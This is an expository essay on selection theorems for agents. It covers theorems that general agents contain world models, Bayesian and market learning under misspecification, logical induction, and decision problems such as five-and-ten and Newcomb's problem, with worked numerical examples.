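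This result requires an agent that copes with interventions on every relevant variable. An agent that copes with fewer may have learned only part of the model. The observer must know what the agent is trying to achieve, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The result does not hold for a few finely balanced environments. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that determine its success, which is reasonable for diagnosis or image classification but not for driving a car. Richens and Everitt expected that this last assumption could be dropped. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to a class of sequential decisions.

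### Pursuing many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions change the environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. A world model is a table of estimates of these probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

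The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning that it chooses each action based on a goal and the history so far. Its choices are deterministic. A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ at depth n if, for every composite goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

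Such an agent's choices can reveal a transition probability. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and an examiner who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal. The robot succeeds if it presses a green button and the hatch then opens at most k times in ten pulls, or if it presses a red button and the hatch then opens more than k times in ten pulls. The robot can always reset the hatch and return to the lever, and it has no deadline. Its chance of success therefore depends only on which button it presses and how likely the lever is to open the hatch.

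| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | green |

As the examiner raises k, an optimal robot switches from red to green when k reaches 3, so the examiner estimates the probability as 3 out of 10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may pick the worse button only if that button's chance of success is at least 90% of the other's. The two chances aren't that close in any row, so this robot also switches at 3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and the examiner would need more pulls to get a good estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete world model.

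Pressing the button counts as one simple goal and each pull adds two (getting to the lever and pulling it, then getting the required result), so 25 pulls make a goal of depth 51. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / (50 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.033 at depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must reveal the probability to within 0.1 at depth 501. Even a low success rate on long tasks therefore requires accurate information about the environment. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If the probability is 0.01 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error at depth 51 can be as large as 0.021, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

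The examiner uses only the agent's choices and follows the same procedure for every agent that meets the standard, however engineers built or trained it. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. An engineer can avoid writing a world model into the agent, but any agent that reaches this level of competence will have acquired the same information.

That information is less than a full causal model. If two features of the environment change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which one influences the other. It would need to know the direction of influence only if someone intervened on one of them. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment.

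### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

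With goals of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the best-trained agents, increasing the depth from 10 to 50 reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.034, but increasing it to 600 only reduced it to 0.031. Most of this remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. Over 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

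All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average performance was good. The experiment shows only that an examiner who can't see an agent's model can recover much of its content from the agent's behaviour. It doesn't show that model-free agents acquire world models, since every agent in it had an explicit model and used it to plan.

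### Agents with fewer goals

The theorem depends on the agent being able to pursue many goals over many steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that cares only about the next state need not know any transition probability, even if it performs perfectly. It needs to know only which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. Its choices don't determine any transition probability, because the same choices would be optimal if all actions had identical effects, and any given probability could then be anything from 0 to 1. They do give some information about which actions are more likely to work. If an optimal agent presses one button rather than another to open a hatch, the first button must be at least as likely to open it.

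An agent with a single long-term goal is an intermediate case. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an observer learns about an environment from the best policy for one goal, maximizing reward over time. Each state has a fixed reward, and the rewards are not all equal. At first, the observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely.

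If there are n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Relabelling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so every policy is best in an equal share of environments. Ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

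With 20 states and five actions, specifying a policy without memory or randomness takes about 46 bits. A complete description of the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the best policy for one goal reveals only a small part of the model. The result covers only perfectly optimal policies of this kind, but it suggests that the complete model in the earlier theorem comes from the range of goals rather than from success itself.

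So it matters which goals evolution or training rewards. Harwood and colleagues find the earlier theorem's goals unnatural. Few animals, for example, have to make a lever work at most 12 times out of 25. Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only a small subset of the composite goals, and that other sets of tasks would probably suffice. They suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to solve either-or navigation problems without a trial run, perhaps because failure meant death. They think this could explain how abilities such as imagination arose without any special environmental cause. However, the theorem doesn't show that any animal's ancestors faced enough problems of this kind.

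The goals can at least be simpler. The lever goal allows many sequences of successes and failures, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) needs only goals with two alternatives. For example, the robot might have to get either one opening on a single pull or s failures in a row. If the hatch opens with probability 0.3, three failures in a row have a probability of 0.34 and four have a probability of 0.24. The robot will therefore bet on failure when s is 3 and on success when s is 4. From this switch alone, the examiner can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. Richens and colleagues used similar queries in their earlier experiment. Cifuentes proved that with such goals the error falls roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem.

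### Average performance and random choices

Real agents often choose partly at random, and they may do well on average while failing badly at some tasks. Nayebi allows for both by treating each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose one side of a bet wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w. Its regret, as a share of the best possible result, is 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w. If its regret is 0.03, it picks the worse side 4% of the time.

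More generally, if the better side wins with probability ½ + m,

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Picking the worse side of a bet adds more regret when the bet is more lopsided, so an agent with low regret can only rarely make that mistake on lopsided bets. Low regret hardly constrains what the agent does when the two sides are almost equally good. The same reasoning applies to average regret. If an agent's average regret is 0.03, and at least half of its bets are as lopsided as 80 to 20, then it picks the worse side of those bets at most 8% of the time on average.

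From this, Nayebi derived a version of the world-model theorem in which low average regret implies that the examiner's estimates are accurate on average. This weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, deep enough goals make the possible error arbitrarily small for any failure rate below 1. But in Nayebi's version, an average regret of 0.1 allows an average error of at least 0.1 however deep the goals are, because an agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about some of the transitions.

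Even a perfect table of transition probabilities doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi's proof uses two devices, and we can picture each as a lamp with two buttons. In the first device, a hidden coin toss determines whether the lamp lights, whichever button the agent presses. In the second, the coin toss determines which of the two buttons will light the lamp. Each button works half the time in both devices, so their transition probabilities are the same. Suppose the agent presses the left button and the lamp lights. With the first device, the right button would have lit it too, but with the second it would not. An agent could therefore be optimal on all the examiner's goals, and the examiner still couldn't tell from its choices which device it has.

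### Hidden states and memory

When the agent can't see the full state of its environment, Nayebi replaces the table of transition probabilities with predictions about tests. Each test specifies a series of actions and a set of observations that might follow. Given what the agent has seen and done so far, each test has some probability of succeeding. An agent with the right probabilities for all tests can predict everything it might observe, so these probabilities serve as its world model. To find out what the agent has learned, the examiner asks it to bet on whether each test will succeed.

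Fair bets alone don't reveal the probabilities. Suppose a light is about to turn permanently green or permanently red, and the agent can't affect which. If green is more likely, the agent should bet on a test succeeding whenever constant green would make it succeed, and against it otherwise. This rule is the same whether the probability of green is 60% or 90%, so even perfect bets may not reveal which it is.

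The examiner can solve this by offering a choice between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If that chance is 70%, the agent should enter the lottery when the probability of green is 60% but bet on green when it is 90%. Varying the lottery has the same effect as varying the ticket price in the barometer example. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). Ten lotteries therefore give a typical error of at most 0.05 if the agent never makes a mistake, or 0.15 if its average regret is 0.01.

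Nayebi's memory theorem is about what an agent must remember. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* notes that the earlier theorems treat an agent as a mapping from known tasks to policies, and recover a model by querying that mapping. An agent that can't see the full state must also choose what to store, and it may face situations that look the same but call for different actions.

A hypothetical delivery robot reaches a junction that looks the same whether it came from the north or the south. The left corridor leads to the loading dock with probability 0.8 if the robot came from the north and 0.2 if it came from the south. The robot has to bet on whether the left corridor leads to the dock. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two histories, it must bet on the left corridor with the same probability q in both cases. Its regret is 0.75(1 − q) if it came from the north and 0.75q if it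 came from the south. The average of the two is 0.375 for every value of q, so choosing at random doesn't help.

If one in ten cases in the evaluation is like this, merging the two histories adds at least 0.0375 to the robot's average regret. A robot with lower average regret therefore can't be merging them in all those cases. The theorem doesn't require the robot to remember anything else about its journey. As Nayebi puts it, no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

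If the tests fall into blocks, such as navigation and cooking, low regret also requires the agent's memory to keep the distinctions that matter in each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, though a single undivided memory would meet this requirement if it held enough information. The requirement is weak for rare tasks. With an average regret of 0.01 and bets as lopsided as the robot's, the agent can lose these distinctions in at most about 5% of cases for a block that makes up half the tests. The theorem sets no limit for a block that makes up 1% of the tests.

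If the right bet depends on lasting conditions, such as whether the surroundings are dangerous, the agent must track them in its memory. Nayebi compares the functional role of these memory variables to that of emotions, without claiming that such an agent feels anything.

The convergence result compares two agents that face the same tests and whose regret approaches zero. If neither agent's memory makes any distinctions beyond those the tests require, the two memories must be the same except in how they encode the information. This would help explain why networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations. But the theorem assumes that the memories contain nothing superfluous, and selection would favour such memories only if storing extra information were penalised, as it is for the gooder regulator. Without that penalty, two equally capable agents could remember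 very different things.

### Containing a model and using one

In these theorems, an agent "contains a world model" if an examiner could work out the environment's probabilities from what the agent does. A list of the robot's choices in the lever example meets this standard, because it shows where the robot switches from red to green. But an agent could look up its answers in such a list without ever using the information to predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

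The result still does more than redescribe behaviour, because it requires the agent to succeed. An agent that meets the performance standard must have got its information about the actual environment from somewhere, whether from its designer, from training or from evolution. The beliefs that Savage's theorem assigns to an agent, by contrast, may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that someone might even assign a world model and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random, which their own theorem's performance standard rules out.

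That makes it essential to know that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if it isn't, one can construct an environment with different transition probabilities in which the same policy would meet the standard. An examiner who sees only the policy can't tell which environment the agent is in, and may recover a model that fits the agent's behaviour but not its environment. In the experiment with 20 states, the researchers could check the recovered probabilities against the true ones, but for a real system in a poorly understood environment, the true ones may be unknown.

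Richens and colleagues suggest that the same procedure can recover the world model an agent believes, even a mistaken one, if we assume that the agent performs well according to that model. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which Brooks would dispute.

Cifuentes found a case in which an agent can "contain" a model of a world it cannot see. He extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5 (tossing a coin between the two buttons always achieves at least half the best possible success). He then extended it to partly hidden environments, including those in which every state looks the same to the agent. With no deadline, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it as many times as required. The only decision that requires knowledge is which button to press first. The agent may achieve its goal without knowing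 it.

This happens because the examiner defines the goals in terms of the environment's real states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would need no information about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. For partly hidden worlds, then, Cifuentes shows that success at goals about real states requires information about those states, while Nayebi shows that success at predicting observations requires a memory that supports those predictions. Nayebi's version is closer to the ordinary idea of an agent that keeps track of its surroundings.

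To find out whether an agent uses its model, researchers have to look inside the agent. They can search a network's internal activity for a representation of the environment, alter that representation, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes accordingly. The theorems give them reason to expect the information to be there, since a network's choices depend on its internal activity. But selection on performance alone can't favour an agent that plans with a model over one that makes the same choices by looking them up. Any preference for planning would have to come from something else, such as a limit on memory or the difficulty of learning many separate answers.

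## Do selection results show how an agent can model a world larger than itself?

As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a complete model of Emmy's world would contain a model of Emmy as big as she is, so her model must be incomplete. The theorems showing that every sufficiently capable agent has a world model assume that the agent's world is finite, has no irreversible events and is unaffected by what the agent thinks, so they apply less directly to her problem than they seem to.

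### Testing the assumptions of the world-model theorems

In the main theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent is a function from goals and histories to actions. The environment's state can include a robot's battery level or arm position, but not the process that chooses its actions.

If the environment's state includes an agent's 100-bit memory, the environment has at least 2^100 states, and a table of transition probabilities needs at least as many rows. The memory cannot hold that table. It might hold a short program that generates the table, if the world's laws are simple enough. The agent would then need time to run the program, and working out what follows from known laws is the problem of logical uncertainty.

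If success at long tasks requires accurate information about every transition, as the theorem implies, then an agent too small to hold that information must fail at some of those tasks. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that training an AI agent that generalises widely is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and that where nobody can learn such a model in advance, the agent has to keep learning as it acts. So Emmy will fail at some tasks, but the theorem doesn't show which parts of the world she should leave out of her model.

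The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes its own destruction. In the lever example, the robot presses green to bet on at most k openings in ten pulls, or red to bet on more than k. If an opening destroyed the robot, it could complete ten pulls only if the hatch stayed shut for the first nine. Two openings would be impossible, so green would be the better choice for every k of 1 or more, however likely the hatch was to open. With k at 0, green would be a bet on ten failures, and red a bet on nine failures followed by an opening. The examiner would therefore learn only whether the hatch is more likely than not to open.

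Other goals would reveal more. Cifuentes's bet between one opening on a single pull and several failures in a row would still work, because the robot does not have to do anything after an opening. It is harder to explain how the robot could have learned the probability, since the first opening it saw would have been the last. Nayebi makes the same assumption and says it excludes permanently isolated regions, not realistic control problems. But the irreversible outcome matters most to an animal deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar berry.

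A selection process can acquire this kind of information even though no individual can. If a berry kills three in ten of the animals that eat it, lineages that avoid it will tend to spread, and their members will act as if they knew the berry was dangerous, even though none of them has experienced the danger. The world-model theorems do not describe this process, because they assume an agent that already succeeds.

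The transition probabilities must also stay fixed. They can include the world's responses to the agent's actions, but they don't stay fixed if something responds to the agent's predictions. Suppose a rival reads the robot's memory and jams the hatch whenever the robot expects it to open. The same action in the same state then has different effects, depending on what the robot predicts. In Nayebi's theorems for partly hidden environments, the agent places its bets through a "report bit" that has no effect on the environment. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because an agent could always commit to a bet privately. But Emmy's private commitments are physical events in her world, and other things in that world can react to them.

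### When every hypothesis is false

Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee even without realizability, when the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant call this guarantee bounded loss. If an agent gives a hypothesis a starting weight of w, the agent assigns any series of observations at least w times the probability that the hypothesis does. An agent that starts with eight equally weighted hypotheses therefore never falls more than three bits behind the best of them in total, measured by the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, even if all eight are false. But the guarantee compares the agent only with its own hypotheses, so it is of little use if they all predict badly.

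Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where the agent's beliefs go in such cases. As evidence accumulates, they concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for much larger sets of hypotheses. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an event has probability p and a hypothesis gives it probability q, the divergence is

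p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the average log score that the hypothesis loses per observation, compared with the truth.

Suppose it rains on 70% of days, independently, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of rain is 50% and that it is 80%. The divergences are 0.082 and 0.028 (using natural logarithms), so 80% is closer. If the agent starts with equal confidence in both and sees 70 rainy days out of 100, the odds in favour of 80% are

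(0.8/0.5)^70 × (0.2/0.5)^30 ≈ 224 to 1.

The agent is now almost certain of something false, and more evidence only makes it more confident. If someone offers it a 75-cent ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and repeats the offer each day, it will buy every time and lose five cents a day on average.

When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, beliefs may never settle, and Berk gave an example in which they don't converge in any sense. In a simpler case, the true chance of rain is 50% and the agent's two hypotheses are 40% and 60%. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each dry day divides them by 1.5. After 100 days, there is typically a surplus of about ten rainy or ten dry days, which gives odds of about 58 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. The agent will keep switching forever between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

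Acting on false hypotheses adds another difficulty, because an agent's actions affect what it observes. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such agents and note that their actions sometimes fail to converge. For example, a man might be sure that one of two lakes is good, with a 60% chance of a fish each day, and the other poor, with a 40% chance, when in fact both are poor. While he fishes in the north lake, his catches suggest that the south lake is the good one, so he moves there, where his catches suggest the opposite and he moves back. He always believes that the lake he has chosen offers at least a 50% chance, so he would turn down an offer of nine fish every twenty days to stay at home, although he catches only about eight in that time.

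Markets select among beliefs in much the same way as Bayes' rule does. Suppose two traders bet on rain and, like Kelly bettors, maximise their expected log wealth, so each divides her wealth between rain and no rain in proportion to her probabilities. One gives rain an 80% chance and the other gives it 50%. After a rainy day, the first trader's wealth is multiplied by 0.8 divided by the price of a rain ticket, and the second's by 0.5 divided by the same price. The ratio of their wealth is therefore multiplied by 0.8/0.5, the same factor by which a Bayesian would update the odds between their two beliefs. If they start with equal wealth and it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, the first trader ends up with about 224 times as much as the second.

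In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved more generally that in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, whether a consumer survives in the long run depends only on their beliefs and how heavily they discount the future. Other things being equal, the market selects for Bayesian learners who initially gave the truth some chance, and among these it favours those with fewer parameters to learn.

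Learning costs money even when it works. If one trader knows from the start that the chance of rain is 70% and another begins by treating every possible chance of rain as equally likely, the first will have about nine times as much money as the second after 100 days with 70 rainy ones, and about 87 times as much after 10,000 days with 7,000 rainy ones. The second trader's predictions become excellent, but her share of the wealth still shrinks towards zero.

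None of this requires anyone to be right. In the market with beliefs of 50% and 80%, the price of a rain ticket is the average of the two, weighted by wealth. The price would be exactly right, at 70 cents, if the traders who believe in 80% held twice as much money as the others. But that division doesn't last, because wealth moves to the traders who believe in 80% and pushes the price toward 80 cents.

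Blume and Easley's conclusion can also fail when markets are incomplete, because survival can then depend on tastes as well as beliefs. If people can save but cannot bet on the return, someone who overestimates it may save more and so outlast a better-informed neighbour. Animals live in something closer to an incomplete market, since they cannot place a separate bet on each event that affects them.

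These results help with realizability by showing which false belief selection will favor. However, Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for an agent inside its world, with foundations as strong as those Bayesianism gives to an agent outside it. The theorems assume a set of hypotheses or traders, but much of Emmy's difficulty is choosing a small set that will serve her well.

### Betting on mathematics

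Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit, even if nobody has calculated it.

An agent that instead starts with imperfect probabilities and updates them on whatever it proves faces the realizability problem again. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a rich enough theory, so every hypothesis about mathematics that the agent can hold is false. According to Demski and Garrabrant, its beliefs swing wildly as it proves more theorems.

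*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a different standard and treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner publishes its prices each day, while a slow process of deduction reveals more and more theorems. A trader is a strategy that places orders based on the prices so far, and these orders must vary continuously with the prices. The trader must also be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

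A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings, given what deduction has revealed so far, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. This is weaker than requiring that nobody can make a Dutch book against the reasoner, because someone with unlimited time to think could still profit from its ignorance.

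Several good properties follow from this requirement. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader could sell a share for each digit and make five cents per share on average, so a logical inductor's price must approach ten cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the digits. Or suppose a simple rule generates a series of true statements with ever longer proofs. If the price kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make at least ten cents and buy again. The price must therefore approach a dollar, which can happen long before anyone finds the proofs.

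Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the standard. For any single trader, there are prices at which it gains nothing by trading. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day and limiting how much each can lose. It then finds prices at which the combined trader gains nothing by trading.

The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use. It also does not make decisions, even about what to think about next. Its guarantees concern only what happens eventually, so if we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. On any given day the algorithm is smaller than the body of truths it is reasoning about, but it handles them by using more computing power every day, without limit. Emmy cannot do this, having a limited lifetime and a brain of fixed size.

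The algorithm simulates a market. Wentworth later proved a converse, that every logical inductor, however it works, produces the same prices as some market containing all the efficiently computable traders. Any series of prices will balance supply and demand if the market includes an extra trader who always takes the other side of everyone else's orders. This trader's losses are the other traders' gains, which are limited because nobody can exploit a logical inductor's prices. A large enough starting budget will therefore keep the extra trader from running out of money.

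This has the same form as a coherence theorem, except that any strategy that meets a standard of non-exploitability behaves like a market instead of an expected utility maximiser. Wentworth has suggested viewing logical inductors as the subject of a selection theorem, and connects the result to his argument that committees should replace single utility functions in many models of agents. As with the coherence theorems, the equivalence concerns behaviour, so it does not show that the strategy contains traders.

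Logical induction is the clearest case so far of one piece of work contributing to both programmes. It addresses an open problem on Demski and Garrabrant's list as they posed it, using a criterion from which one can derive a type signature. But it is weak as a prediction about evolved or trained agents, because no animal faces every efficient trading strategy in its natural environment and no training process runs forever.

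In the logical induction algorithm, selection happens inside the reasoner. Traders that spot patterns make money and gain influence over the prices, while traders that keep losing run out of money. The reasoner uses this process to cope with mathematics it cannot fully work out. The algorithm therefore addresses how a limited agent might reason, whereas most selection theorems concern which agents exist.

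### A map that falsifies itself

In some worlds, an accurate model is impossible because the model is part of the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mapmaker who wants to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map the mapmaker draws will be false.

Games create the same problem. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who could predict each other perfectly would each have to be a step ahead of the other. Game theorists avoid this contradiction by having each player choose each move with probability one third. If one player does this, the other loses nothing by doing it too. But this solution, a Nash equilibrium, assumes that each player already knows how the other behaves. Players who had to learn this would need to start by giving some probability to each other's true behaviour, which game theorists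 call having a grain of truth. If each player tries to predict the other by simulating it, each simulation contains another simulation, so neither player ever finishes.

Reflective oracles solve this problem by answering at random in cases where any definite answer would be wrong. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". The oracle gives each answer half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and neither answer is wrong. Agents with access to such an oracle can model themselves and each other in the same way as they model anything else. But the oracle is a theorist's construction rather than something that selection favours, and the agents still need unlimited processing power.

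A logical inductor deals with similar paradoxes without an oracle. One such paradox involves a series of statements, one for each day, that are true if the reasoner prices them below 80 cents on that day. Traders want to buy when the price is below 80 cents, because a share is then worth a dollar, and sell when it is above, because the share is then worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price converges to 80 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on well enough to make a reliable profit. Similarly, if builders sent a road east whenever the map gave that route less than a 50% chance, a logical inductor drawing a long series of such maps would come to give the eastern route almost exactly 50%.

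A logical inductor learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, provided that those beliefs follow a pattern someone could write down efficiently. So at least one selection result covers a reasoner that models itself, and it assumes only that nobody can exploit the reasoner. The result doesn't cover choices, so it leaves open how an agent should reason about an action it can prove it won't take.

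The world-model theorems cover only part of an agent's self-model. If a robot's battery affects whether it can finish a task, and the tests include such tasks, the robot can achieve low regret only if its memory tracks the charge. But if the robot has to bet on where a road will be built, and the builders wait to see its bet before deciding, Nayebi's theorem does not apply. Its measure of regret assumes that each outcome has a probability that doesn't depend on the bet. None of these theorems shows when selection will favour agents that model their own reasoning at all.

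### Tables and atoms

An agent that can't track every atom has to use high-level models, which may contradict its more detailed ones. Moving between the two matters for goals as well as predictions, because everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models. People can still keep their values when physicists change their minds about what matter is made of.

When selection favors using less memory, it can produce a coarse model suited to a given set of tasks, like the one in the gooder regulator theorem. That theorem does not yield several models of the same thing or a way to translate between them.

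In 2021, Wentworth conjectured that a wide range of selection processes would favour agents that reason with natural abstractions. A natural abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant to things far away from it. For example, a table's position and shape affect things across the room, but the exact motion of each of its atoms makes almost no difference there. Wentworth also expected evolved agents to have goals about such abstractions. He expected to find theorems for both claims, but they are still conjectures. If they are true, very different agents should divide the world into much the same objects.

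Nayebi's convergence theorem supports a narrower claim than Wentworth's conjecture, because the distinctions its two agents share come from the tests they both face. The conjecture also requires that the world's structure lead different selection processes to test for the same things. Otherwise, an agent that succeeds at very different tasks from ours might have no concept that corresponds to a table.

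## Which way of making decisions does selection favour?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes five dollars instead of ten because it finds a proof that taking the ten would earn it nothing. Natural selection favours taking the ten, since creatures that kept taking five would lose out to creatures that took ten, whatever either could prove. But if the world also contains copies of the agent, or others who can predict it, the choice that selection favours depends on what the process compares. Training that compares an agent's actions with each other can favour the opposite choice from competition between whole agents.

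### Actions with probability zero

The usual way to evaluate an action is to calculate how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes it:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action).

An agent that knows it will take the five assigns probability zero to taking the ten. The right-hand side is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent has no estimate of the value of taking the ten.

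Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. An agent that acts on the shortest proofs it can find will take the ten in a simple universe, where it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But in a universe that is harder to predict, those proofs get longer while the spurious proof stays short. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own choice ensures that no action has probability zero, but this may not help much. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can now calculate what to expect on the right, but only for a world in which it is malfunctioning, so it may avoid the right path because of the malfunction rather than anything about the path.

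Exploration is more promising. If the agent sometimes acts at random, as many learning algorithms do, and can't predict when, it will eventually try each bill and find out what it is worth. However, an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee or punish a single random theft, so exploration can teach the agent that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer won't hire an agent whose policy is to steal.

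*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) removes the apparent circularity by separating the agent's model from reality. The model of what each action would lead to exists before the agent acts and helps cause the action. This explains how a choice can depend on expectations about actions the agent never takes. It doesn't explain which expectations are correct, since the agent that takes the five also acts on an existing belief about the ten.

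### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. You can take only an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause. Your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by the outcomes you should expect on learning that you have taken them. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so this theory recommends "one-boxing". Updateless decision theory, under which you follow the policy your earlier self would have committed to, also recommends one-boxing. Functional decision theory, a close relative,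 does too. It selects the best output for your decision procedure, given that the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure.

Updateless and evidential decision theory disagree in a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card. She then loses an average of 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. Under updateless decision theory she therefore hides a low card, whereas under evidential decision theory she shows it once she has seen it.

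### What a learner can settle on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what ordinary learning algorithms do in such situations. Linsefors suggested in the discussion of *Selection Theorems* that the paper contained a selection theorem, and Wentworth replied that it was "definitely a selection theorem".

The paper studies environments that respond to an agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, as well as to the actions themselves. For example, suppose a self-driving car can drive carefully or aggressively. If it picks a style at random each day and other drivers don't know which, careful driving may give better results. But if people learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut in front of them, making careful driving slower and less safe than the random trials suggested.

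The learners in the paper estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and takes one box with probability p. The predictor can read this probability but can't foresee individual choices, so it fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000p on average, and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The average value of the whole policy is

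p × 1,000,000p + (1 − p) × (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

| Chance of taking one box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

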